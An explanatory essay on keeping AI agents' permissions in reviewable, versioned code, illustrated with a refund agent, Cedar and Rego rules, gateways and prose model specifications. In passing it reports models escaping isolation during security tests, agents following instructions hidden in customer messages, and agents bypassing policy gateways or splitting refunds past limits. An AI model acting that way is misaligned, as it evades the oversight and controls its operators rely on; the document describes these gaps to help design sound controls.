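# Writing AI agents' permissions and rules as reviewable, versioned code

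## What is an agent policy, and what would make someone accountable for it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through software tools. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move money, and they limit what the agents may do with written instructions, permission lists and machine-readable rules. Some companies keep those limits in files, as programmers keep source code, with a record of what changed, when, and under whose name. They hope this will make someone accountable for what the agent does.

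Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. Software around the model sends it the conversation so far, then searches the reply for a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, query a service or change data. If there is one, the software may ask a person for permission before carrying it out. It then adds the result to the conversation and starts again, until the model's reply marks the task as finished. This software is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

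Take an invented online shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for $80 back. The model produces a short piece of structured text with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. The harness still has to pick out the request and pass it to the payment service, so a limit can work on the model before it produces the request, or on the request afterwards. The shop's rules, in plain English, are these:

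- The agent may look up the orders of the customer it is talking to, and nobody else's.
- The agent may refund up to $100 without asking anyone.
- For anything larger, an employee must approve the refund first.
- The agent must never refund more than $500, or pay a card other than the one that paid for the order.

Each of these sentences is an agent policy, which is any statement, in prose or code, of what an agent must, may or must not do.

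### Where a limit can live

The shop could put its $100 limit in any of six places, which differ a good deal in what someone can read afterward.

| Place | What the limit looks like there | Is there a readable file? |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | A learned tendency to be careful with payments | No |
| System prompt | A sentence in the text that the harness sends ahead of the conversation | Only if someone keeps the text in a file |
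| Context file | A sentence in a prose instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Yes |
| Permission settings | An entry that refers refund requests to a person | Yes, though some entries stay on one machine |
| External policy engine | A rule that compares the amount with 100 | Yes, if the team keeps the rules in files |
| Access rights of the agent's account | A cap in the payment service on what that login can refund | Only if the team manages the account through files |

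Training, system prompts and context files work only by influencing the model. They make a $400 request less likely, but if the model produces one anyway, they can't stop the harness from passing it on. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page for context files in the coding agent Claude Code, describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites evaluations in which agents complied with individual policies only about 80 to 86% of the time. It also cites a survey that found context files in 90.6% of 2,853 open-source repositories. That survey probably drew on projects that already used agents, since Robbes and colleagues estimated adoption across GitHub at 15 to 20% in 2025.

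Permission settings, policy engines and account rights act on the request itself. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, the harness, not the model, applies the permission lists. It first checks the rules that block a tool call, then those that refer it to a person, then those that allow it, so a broad block overrides a narrower permission. The lists can match a value exactly or by a pattern, but they can't test whether it is more than 100. A shop that relied on them alone would therefore have to send either all refunds or no refunds to an employee.

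An external engine can make that comparison. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service in which a gateway intercepts each request for a tool, an engine checks it against the rules, and the service logs the decision. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made the service generally available in March 2026, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that security and compliance staff can write the rules without touching the agent's code. An older kind of control is to limit an account's access rights. For example, the payment service can refuse all refunds above $500 from the agent's login, whatever produced the request.

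*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that operate while a model runs, makes a similar distinction and suggests that engines and gateways outside the model may hold up better than controls that depend on it. Some evidence suggests that a model's surroundings greatly affect how it behaves. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) relays a result from OpenAI, whose models had broken out of their isolation during internal security tests in July 2026. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and system prompt of a released product. The comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so it can't show which of the two caused the drop.

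Gertler and colleagues also warn against treating the controls as a single security layer. A sandbox limits which files and networks a program can reach, but it can work perfectly while the permissions inside it fail. The shop's agent might be able to contact only the payment service and still refund the wrong customer.

Some limits are recorded in files that hardly anyone will read. When a Claude Code user answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness can save a lasting rule to a local settings file. By default, the agent also writes notes to itself based on people's corrections and loads them at the start of later sessions. Those notes are plain text, but they are stored on one person's computer, outside the project's repository.

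### One change, followed through a repository

Version control is software that records changes to files over time. People can use it to compare versions, return to an old one and, as Git's *About Version Control* puts it, "see who last modified something". Git is the system most programmers use. A repository is a set of files and the recorded history of their changes.

Suppose the shop keeps its refund rules in a repository, and the support manager wants to raise the limit for unapproved refunds to $250. The manager edits one line and saves a commit, a snapshot with its own identifier that records what changed, when and by whom. A text diff compares the new version with the old one line by line, with a minus sign for what went and a plus sign for what came:

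```
- The agent may refund up to $100 without asking anyone.
+ The agent may refund up to $250 without asking anyone.
```

The manager then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues can read the diff there and comment on single lines, automated tests can run, and the change can be merged only after it passes the reviews and checks the project requires.

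The shop may want finance to see any change to the limits. On GitHub, someone can list the finance lead as the owner of the rules file in a file called CODEOWNERS, and an administrator can then block merging until an owner approves. GitHub's *About code owners* describes some weaknesses in this arrangement. If a file has two owners, only one has to approve. GitHub skips any line with a syntax error, and it assigns no owner if the name does not exist or the person lacks write access. A misspelled name can therefore leave the refund rules with no required owner, and the only sign is an error shown to people who open the CODEOWNERS file or query GitHub for errors. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, because otherwise someone could try to avoid finance's review by first proposing a change to the list of owners.

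Six months later, an auditor wants to know where the $250 came from. The auditor uses Git's "blame" feature, which GitHub defines as showing the last modification to each line, generally with the revision, author and time. The auditor finds the manager's name, then follows the commit to its pull request and finds the finance lead's approval. If somebody has since fixed a typo in that line, blame shows that person's name instead, and the auditor has to go back one more step.

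Infrastructure as code applies this routine to machines. Engineers describe servers, networks and access rights in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates them, so nobody has to set them up by hand on a cloud provider's website. The shop could define the rights of its agent's account this way, and widening them would then require a pull request like the manager's.

*An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) defines policy as code as executable rules that a dedicated engine evaluates, returning an answer such as allow, warn or deny. In the paper's example, a company wants every server to carry a label for cost tracking. Terraform files describe the servers, and a rule in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, checks the planned changes and lists each server without the label. *Data Governance for Generative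 and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can maintain fast-changing rules in firewall consoles and spreadsheets, so teams write, version, test and deploy them like software. Foalem and colleagues found Open Policy Agent in 29% of the 399 public repositories they studied, and Cedar, the language behind AWS's agent rules, in 4%.

### Accountability as a relationship

The auditor now has two names and a date, but we need to define "accountable" before we can say whether anyone is accountable.

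In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens tried to make long-standing complaints about the European Union's accountability deficits testable. He thought "accountability" had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

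The forum in Bovens's definition has to be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must feel obliged to come forward, which rules out a report that an organization publishes when it suits. Consequences don't have to follow, but they must be possible, because otherwise, Bovens holds, the actor is only providing information. They can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a damaged reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and leave it to a parliament to apply pressure.

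Transparency fails the test for a similar reason. It may give a forum the information it needs, but it does not require anyone to look. The shop could publish its whole repository, including every change to the refund limits, and still nobody would be entitled to call the manager in.

In the shop, the actors are the support manager who proposed the $250 limit and the finance lead who approved it. Seen from outside, the actor is the shop itself. The refund agent is not an actor, because Bovens's actor is a person or an organization. The agent can produce an explanation on request, but it can't lose a job or pay a fine. The forum might be the head of finance, an internal auditor or a consumer regulator.

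In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens later called the looser usage "accountability as a virtue", meaning a good quality that people ascribe to an organization. The narrower sense is "accountability as a mechanism". A tidy version history may well earn a company praise for the virtue. The mechanism is easier to check, because it depends on whether the auditor can make the manager answer.

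### Four properties of a policy

The phrase "policy in version control" covers several benefits, and a policy can have any of them without the others.

A policy is reviewable if someone other than its author can read it and tell what it permits. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) calls for a format that a lawyer could use without learning a complex policy language. Plain English meets that standard, but it can differ from the code it accompanies. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the English description of a refund tool's limit is $500 or less, but the rule itself allows only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. A prompt in a web console that keeps no earlier versions is reviewable and nothing more, since people with a login can read it but can't compare it with last month's version.

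Something is diffable if a program can list exactly what changed between two versions of it. Plain text files are diffable. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a harness whose editable parts are all files, "so an edit is a diff". But something diffable may still be unreadable. A program can list every number that differs between two releases of a model's weights, and no reader could tell from that list whether the new model grants refunds more freely.

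To be attributable, a rule must be traceable to the person who wrote or approved it, and ideally so must each action that the rule allowed. Commits and approvals link rules to people. Linking actions is harder because a policy engine compares fields that already exist, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, and does not connect an agent's session to a commit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes logging which version of the policy was in force at every step. Gertler and colleagues would also record the old and new values of each change, who or what requested it, and who authorized it. The requester may not be a person, since coding agents now edit parts of their own configuration. A system prompt in a repository is the standard example of a policy that is attributable but not binding. The commit history shows the manager's name for the $250 sentence, but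 the agent can still refund $400 if no other control is in place.

A policy is binding if software applies it to every request it covers, whatever the model produces. The "don't ask again" answer is binding because the harness applies it in later sessions, but no colleague reviewed it. A refund cap set in the payment service through a login shared by five employees is also binding, but nobody can tell which of them set it. A policy binds only the requests that its software receives and recognizes. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning "git push" doesn't match the same command written another way, and AWS's engine checks only the requests that pass through its gateway.

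The claim to test is that reviewable, diffable and attributable policies improve accountability only where they inform a forum that can act. Say the $250 limit attracts fraud and costs the shop $60,000 in a month. Within minutes, anyone with access to the repository can find the old limit, the new one, the manager's name and the finance lead's approval. That covers much of the information Bovens's forum would want. Accountability also depends on whether an auditor opens the history, whether the manager has to reply, and whether a bad answer has consequences. It matters, too, whether the limit was binding. If it was only written in a prompt, the manager could argue that the agent might have ignored the old limit as well.

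A manager who expects to see their own name beside the line may choose the number with more care, even if no auditor ever looks. Bovens grants that accountability is also about prevention and anticipation. But the manager has to anticipate being asked to explain the choice, and where nobody has ever had to explain a merged change, it is not obvious why a name in the history would make anyone careful.

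## How do Rego and Cedar control what an agent does?

Rego or Cedar rules can stop an agent's action, such as issuing a refund, only if a policy engine evaluates them. Another program then has to block the action if the engine denies it.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for keeping both programs outside the agent. A model can't reliably tell commands from data, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a customer's message. Checks in each tool's code are more reliable than a prompt, but they are hard to audit because they are scattered across many tools. AWS instead puts a single checkpoint between the agent and its tools.

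### From the tool call to the payment

Suppose the shop runs on a platform that several retailers share. Each retailer is a tenant, with its own orders and its own refund agent. When the customer with the cracked kettle asks for $80 back, the call takes this path:

1. The model produces a tool call with the order number and the amount.
2. The harness sends the call to a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the payment service.
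3. The gateway reads the agent's identity from its login token, looks up the order in the shop's database and assembles a request for the policy engine.
4. The engine tests the request against the rules and answers allow or deny.
5. If the answer is allow, the gateway passes the call to the payment service. If it is deny, the gateway returns an error, and the model can try something else or tell the customer.
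6. The gateway records the request, the answer and the rules that produced it in the decision log.

The request in step 3 has four parts. The principal is whoever is asking, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context holds other details, such as the amount. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, the kettle request looks like this:

```
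{
  "principal": { "id": "refund-agent-7", "tenant": "north-street" },
  "action": "IssueRefund",
  "resource": { "order": "1182", "tenant": "north-street" },
  "context": { "amount": 80, "orderAgeDays": 12 }
}
```

It matters where each value comes from. Here the model supplied only the order number and the amount. If it gets the amount wrong, the limit still works, because the payment service pays exactly the amount that the engine checked. But the order's age is a fact about the world, and if the model supplied it and got it wrong, an old order would pass as a new one.

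AWS draws this distinction for a discount rule, in which the customer's tier comes from the login token and the model can't alter it. But in the same post, a rule against refunds more than 90 days after the order uses an order date from the tool's inputs, which the model fills in. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS guide, describes a remedy: before the gateway evaluates the rules, it can run a small program called an interceptor, which can add data to the request.

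### The refund policy in Cedar

The platform needs a simple outer limit on refunds. An agent may refund an order from its own tenant if the amount is under $500, but nobody may refund an order more than 30 days old. In Cedar this takes two rules. The text after each pair of slashes is a comment, which the engine ignores.

```
permit (                                  // allow the request if
  principal is Agent,                     // an agent is asking
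  action == Action::"IssueRefund",        // to issue a refund
  resource is Order                       // on an order
)
when {
  resource.tenant == principal.tenant &&  // of the agent's own tenant, and
  context.amount < 500                    // the amount is under $500
};

forbid (                                  // refuse the request if
  principal,                              // anyone is asking
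  action == Action::"IssueRefund",        // to issue a refund
  resource                                // on anything
)
when {
  context.orderAgeDays > 30               // and the order is over 30 days old
};
```

The amounts here are whole dollars. A shop that refunds cents could count in cents, or use Cedar's separate type for decimal numbers.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, set out how the engine combines rules. It collects all the rules that come out true for a request. If they include at least one permit and no forbid, the answer is allow, and in every other case it is deny. The order of the rules in the file makes no difference. Here are three requests, all for orders of the agent's own tenant:

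| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, order 12 days old | True | False | Allow |
| $650, order 12 days old | False, since 650 is not under 500 | False | Deny, because nothing permits it |
| $80, order 45 days old | True | True | Deny, because forbid overrides permit |

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the $650 refund fails. An $80 refund on another tenant's order would fail for the same reason. With each decision, Cedar returns the identifiers of the rules that determined it. It returns the forbid rule's identifier for the 45-day-old order but none for the $650 request, so an employee who wants to know why that refund failed has to read the permit rules and see why none applied.

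Because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, a security team can write one "never" rule and know that no later permission will create an exception to it. A forbid rule can also cancel a permission that someone meant to keep. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together, the two rules leave gold customers with no refunds.

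Cedar can't return a decision that means "ask an employee first". The shop requires a person to approve refunds above $100, so the engine has to receive that approval as data. For example, the gateway could add an "approved" field to the context once an employee has agreed, and the permit rule could require that field for these refunds.

Before anyone uses the rules, a program called the validator can check them against a schema, which lists the kinds of things that exist and the fields they have:

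```
entity Agent { tenant: String };
entity Order { tenant: String };
action IssueRefund appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Order],
  context: { amount: Long, orderAgeDays: Long }
};
```

If the support manager types `context.ammount`, the validator rejects the rule because the schema has no such field. It also rejects a comparison between a number and text. If the schema marks a field as optional, the rule must check that the field exists before using it. But the validator can't detect that someone typed 5000 where the shop wanted 500, and the security page in Cedar's documentation makes users responsible for writing correct policies.

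### The same policy in Rego

Here is the refund policy again, written for the Open Policy Agent engine, with comments after the hash signs:

```
package refunds                         # the name of this set of rules

default allow := false                  # the answer if no rule gives another

allow if {                              # allow is true if all these lines hold:
    input.action == "IssueRefund"       # the request is for a refund
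    input.resource.tenant == input.principal.tenant  # on the tenant's own order
    input.context.amount < 500          # the amount is under $500
    not too_old                         # and the order is not too old
}

too_old if input.context.orderAgeDays > 30   # true for orders over 30 days old
```

`input` is the JSON document that the gateway sends. Rego has no built-in meaning for "principal" or "tenant", so the author of the rules has to know which fields the document will hold. The kettle request satisfies every line of the `allow` rule, so `allow` is true. The $650 request fails on the amount, so `allow` falls back to its default, false. For the 45-day-old order, `too_old` is true, so the line `not too_old` fails and `allow` is again false.

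This Rego policy denies requests by default and gives the age limit priority only because its author wrote those rules in. Without the `default` line, a refused request would produce no value, and the gateway would need its own way to handle that case. But a Rego rule can return any value, not just true or false. The shop could write a rule that returns "ask an employee" for amounts between $100 and $500, as long as its gateway could handle that result.

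According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, all the lines inside a rule must hold, but when several rules share a name, any one of them is enough. This is easy to get wrong. A sample file in Microsoft's *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*, part of the manual for its Agent Governance Toolkit, has a rule that its comment describes as an unconditional block on file deletion. The rule makes `allow` true for every tool except file deletion, so it permits all the other tools. Administrators can still delete files because another rule makes `allow` true for them.

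A second sample in the tutorial contains a `deny` rule for very long requests. The toolkit's standard query to Open Policy Agent fetches only the value of `allow`, and the `allow` rules don't refer to `deny`, so the `deny` rule has no effect on the answer. A reviewer who knew only Cedar, where a matching `forbid` always denies the request, could easily approve both files.

### When a field is missing

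Now suppose the database lookup fails, and the gateway sends a request for $80 without the order's age. The order is 45 days old.

In Rego, an expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, meaning neither true nor false, so `too_old` is undefined too. The word `not` succeeds when what follows it is false or undefined, so `not too_old` holds and the agent gets its refund. Replacing that line with `too_old != true` would instead make the engine refuse every refund, because `too_old` is only ever true or undefined, and comparing an undefined value gives undefined.

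Cedar also allows the payout. The forbid rule refers to a field that doesn't exist, which causes an error, and in the procedure that Cutler and colleagues describe, the engine ignores any rule that ends in an error. The permit rule is still true, and no forbid rule overrides it. The engine reports which rules failed, but someone has to read the report to notice the problem.

The schema check can prevent this by guaranteeing that a validated rule will never encounter a missing field. But the guarantee covers only requests that match the schema, so the gateway must reject incomplete requests before evaluating them. A simpler safeguard, which works in both languages, is to require an age of 30 days or less in the permit rule. If the age is missing, the permission fails and the request is denied by default.

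An outside test found the same weakness. In Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines*, the security firm Doyensec ran four engines through 27 cases. Rego failed the cases on undefined values and negation. It also failed to enforce a deny rule after a runtime error, and Doyensec predicted the same failure for Cedar without measuring it. Teleport paid for the work, and one of the four engines is its own product. Doyensec advises against using the results to compare engines. Some results look odd, since Rego failed a scaling test with 1,000 sets of data but passed with 10,000 and 100,000. The finding on undefined values is safer to rely on because it matches Open Policy Agent's manual.

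### Expressiveness, speed and analysis

Most published figures comparing Rego and Cedar come from Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar. Most of them did so as employees of AWS, which uses Cedar in its own products.

Rego can express more than Cedar. A Rego rule can search through nested data, match complicated text patterns, call built-in functions and define new ways of combining rules. Cedar has no general loops and only simple text matching. This difference hardly matters for the refund policy, but it would matter for a rule such as "refuse if the customer's note resembles any of last month's fraud reports". *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar*, written by Styra, the company that created Rego, also criticizes Cedar for having an official library only for the Rust programming language.

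Cedar's designers gave up that freedom to make the rules analyzable. Their software translates a set of rules into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The platform could use it to check whether any possible request would let an agent refund another tenant's order, while testing can only try some requests. In the paper's examples, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average. The same method can compare two versions of a policy. The paper argues that a similar tool for Rego would be difficult to build. Rego derives from a query language called Datalog, and no general procedure can decide whether two Datalog programs always give the same answers.

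The paper compares how long Cedar and Rego typically take to make a decision in three sample applications: a shared document drive, a code-hosting site and a to-do list. Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times as fast as Rego. As the document drive grew from 5 each of users, groups, documents and folders to 50 of each, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds and Rego's from 76 to 676 microseconds.

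The choice of applications favored Cedar because all three depend on chains of membership, such as folders inside folders. Cedar has a built-in operator for these chains, while the Rego versions recomputed them for every request. According to the paper, Rego scales far better if the application computes the chains beforehand. The refund policy has no such chains, so the performance gap would probably be smaller there.

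Speed is a weak reason to choose either language for an agent. Even 676 microseconds is less than a thousandth of a second, and a model often takes several seconds to write its reply. How a company connects the engine can matter more. According to its tutorial, Microsoft's toolkit adds 50 to 200 milliseconds per call if it starts Open Policy Agent from the command line each time. That delay is far longer than any decision time in the Cedar paper.

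### Two deployments

Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway in AWS's AgentCore service, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. Tools connect to the gateway through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for describing a tool's name and inputs. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the service generates the Cedar schema from those descriptions, and every policy must pass validation against that schema.

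The refund policy would need some changes to run in AgentCore, where the principal is the logged-in user or AWS account and the resource is the gateway, not the order. The tool's inputs would have to include facts about the order, and the tenant rule would compare one of those inputs with a label from the login token. An interceptor, not the model, should fill in that input, for the reason given earlier.

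AgentCore also uses Cedar before any call is made. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any tool the rules would always forbid, so that tool never reaches the model. When someone attaches a policy to the gateway, the service analyzes the whole set of rules, and if it finds a conflict like the one over gold customers, it rejects the change and describes the problem. The service can also translate rules from plain English into Cedar.

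In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library that developers build into the agent's own program, so no separate gateway is necessary. The toolkit turns a tool's name into a Cedar action by changing its spelling, so `delete_file` becomes `DeleteFile`. A rule against `DeleteFile` would therefore miss a tool called `file_delete`, a name the toolkit's tutorial uses in its Rego samples.

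The toolkit has its own simple rules in YAML, a format for settings files, and checks them before any Rego or Cedar rules. The first YAML rule that matches decides, so if one allowed all refunds, the engine would never reach the Cedar rule against refunding old orders. Forbid still overrides permit within the Cedar file, but a reviewer who reads only that file could be wrong about what the agent may do.

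Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer installs the toolkit and forgets to load any policies, it allows every action, while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies by default. The toolkit does refuse an action if an error occurs during evaluation. Its log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded, so an entry for an allowed refund would not prove that the customer received the money.

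### What the engine does not see

If the refund agent had the payment service's password and could run programs, it could bypass the gateway and call the service directly, without any Rego or Cedar rules being checked. The remedy is to give the password only to the gateway, but companies may find this hard to maintain. Microsoft warns that an agent may receive access to email for one task and still have it during the next, and that its toolkit does not track which passwords and keys an agent has.

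Plain Cedar also gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before. An agent could make ten refunds of $490 in an afternoon, $4,900 in all, and each would pass. Different steps that are each allowed can also be harmful in combination. In Microsoft's example, an agent that is allowed to read the customer database and post chat messages can post the customer list in a public channel.

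A gateway can avoid this problem by keeping the running total itself and adding it to the context. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a new AWS language that builds in this approach. Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. Its interpreter evaluates each condition from a log of those events and passes the result to Cedar as a context field. A rule can require that an event happened within a certain period, or limit how many times it happened or the total amount involved. AgentCore supports Dogwood, so the shop could permit refunds above $100 only if an employee gave approval within the previous hour.

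Such rules are harder to write correctly. InfoQ retells an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. A version that differs by one word adds up requested transfers and stops the third.

AWS's *Temporal policies* lists further gaps. The history covers only one session, so each new session starts a new count, and the agent's software chooses the session's identifier. If the shop opened a session for each customer conversation, a daily cap of $1,000 would apply to each conversation separately. No condition can look back more than 24 hours. A team can also run these rules in a log-only mode, in which the engine records its decisions but blocks nothing. The rule's text is the same whether or not it is enforced.

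The biggest drawback of conditions about history may be that Cedar's tools for proving what a policy allows do not work on them, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) takes the use of history further with a system that records which messages, tool calls and results led to which others, across several agents. Its rules can then track confidential data from one agent to the next.

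Most of what a customer-service agent does is talk, which involves no tool call for the engine to check. The refund agent could promise a customer $600 in the chat. The engine would refuse the payment, but the customer would still have been promised the money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom the airline's chatbot had misled. AgentCore rules can now use a score from a separate content filter, as AWS describes, but those rules' decisions are then only as reliable as the filter.

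### How many written rules can software enforce?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far this kind of control reaches in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They first reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and found that 85% included no verifiable requirement. Some of these had no rules, and others had only instructions such as to refuse "anything unsafe".

They then judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each rule in three sets of written rules, for an airline's service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. They considered six kinds of check, such as testing a call's inputs, requiring the user's confirmation, or blocking other tools until the user has logged in. Many of the checks test a call's inputs, as the refund policy does, although none are written in Rego or Cedar.

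Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Only 5 of the 93 needed the history of earlier steps or a way to trace information, so plain Cedar's lack of memory may matter less often than the examples above suggest. Code could enforce 42 of 51 rules for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car agent and 34 of 57 for the medical records agent. A language model had generated the medical rules, so the other two sets (59 of 69) are probably a better guide to rules that people write. All three agents do a narrow job with a few tools. Hong and colleagues expect it to be much harder to list the rules at all for an agent that can browse the web and run any program.

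They also ran the agents with and without the checks, giving them the full rules in the prompt both times. Without the checks, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the task. The highest figure came from medical tasks in which a simulated user tried to trick the agent. With the checks, the figure was zero by design, since the software rejected every call that broke a rule.

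The checks had no measurable cost in task success, which rose in every comparison:

| Agent and model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The two airline differences could be chance, as there were only 50 tasks. The car and medical gains were statistically significant, although the medical agent did better without checks, at 64%, when it had more general tools. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refused call helps because the agent can see from the error message which rule it broke and try again. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may break fewer rules without checks.

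The zero also depends on the data that the checks receive. To cancel a ticket, the airline agent had to supply a customer number, which the check compared with the number on the ticket. Because the model supplied this number itself, the check would pass if the model gave the ticket owner's number while talking to somebody else. A refund rule that relies on the model's order date has the same weakness.

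The rules that code could not enforce mostly concerned conversation and judgment, such as keeping a neutral tone, inventing nothing, collecting details in a certain order, or offering compensation only to customers who explicitly ask for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a company can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that software can test it. For example, it could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The engine could then enforce the rule perfectly, but a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back for the delay" would get no compensation.

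## Can plain-language instructions serve as the policy?

Prose rules are attractive mainly because they can cover cases their author never thought of, provided the model interprets them roughly as the author would have. For example, a model that reads "offer compensation only to customers who ask for it" can usually tell that "I'd like my money back for the delay" is a request for compensation. Someone who writes rules for a policy engine, by contrast, has to foresee every fact that might matter and give it a field.

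Suppose a flood closes the shop's warehouse, and kettles reach customers five weeks late. The Cedar rule against refunding orders more than 30 days old denies a refund to everyone whose kettle arrived cracked, because its author counted the days from the order. The support manager could instead have written "customers should have a fair chance to report a fault once the parcel arrives". That sentence also covers a postal strike or a lost parcel that turns up months later, and a colleague who has never seen Cedar can object to it.

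OpenAI uses prose for its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The Spec has hard rules, which developers and users can't override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares it to a written constitution, whose drafters can't anticipate every case and have to leave room for interpretation. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions "don't explicitly address". The new version groups the guidance under five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped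 most of the detailed guidance on style.

OpenAI still keeps explicit rules, and its reasons also apply to a refund agent. It accepts that an intelligent model may need few rules in mathematics, where success is easy to define. But a model can't work out how to trade one value off against another through intelligence alone. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would decide everything. Explicit rules also make behavior easier to predict, since a model seldom knows a user's full circumstances.

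*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec that describes two opposite mistakes. One is to obey only the letter of the instructions, which makes a model least useful in the cases people failed to foresee. The other is made by a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI says the model should instead point out what the person may have overlooked and let them decide. Under that guidance, the refund agent would tell an employee about the flood instead of quietly waiving the 30-day limit.

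Mowshowitz's article also shows that outsiders can review a prose policy without programming. Mowshowitz, a writer who had covered an earlier version, worked from a diff of the two texts. Among many small edits, the diff showed that guidance on controlling side effects had moved from a level that nobody can override to one that users can override. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had classified passages such as "love humanity" as style and removed them. Within OpenAI, anyone can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text.

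Prose can be hard for outsiders to read, though. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, but Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution*, a similar document, mainly for its model and says it put precision ahead of accessibility. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### Giving the policy to a second model

A second model can read a prose policy and judge each request against it before the request goes through, so enforcement need not depend on the agent's own compliance. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested this on the prompts that programmers send to coding agents, which may contain passwords, customer data or unreleased plans. The software intercepts each prompt, and a small language model compares it with a 106-line policy file that defines eight categories of sensitive content, gives criteria for deciding, and includes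 12 worked examples. The model answers allow, block or review. The software blocks the prompt if the model takes more than ten seconds or gives an answer the software can't interpret.

The final test had 927 prompts. The model caught 355 of the 368 sensitive ones (96.5%) and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). Park and colleagues generated the prompts artificially, because companies don't share real ones, and did not test the system against skilled attackers. Missing 13 of 368 may be acceptable in a filter for programmers' mistakes. A refund limit with the same failure rate would let through about one oversized refund in 28, and a customer who discovered this could keep asking until one went through.

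Park and colleagues also gave the model the same policy as JSON. With JSON, it caught 92.7% of the sensitive prompts, about 14 fewer prompts than with prose, but it wrongly blocked only 1.3% of the harmless ones, about 10 fewer. They attribute the difference to models learning mostly from ordinary text, and to phrases such as "even if the user frames the request as hypothetical" conveying a purpose that a JSON field does not. Because the experiment compares two ways to instruct a model, it gives no reason to prefer prose to a policy engine, which would not need to interpret either version.

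The paper also reports overall accuracy of 96.8% for prose and 90.7% for JSON, but the JSON figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. With JSON, the model caught 92.7% of the sensitive prompts and blocked 1.3% of the harmless ones, which implies an accuracy of about 96%, close to the figure for prose. The paper may be counting harmless prompts that the model marked for review as errors but not as false alarms, which could explain the difference.

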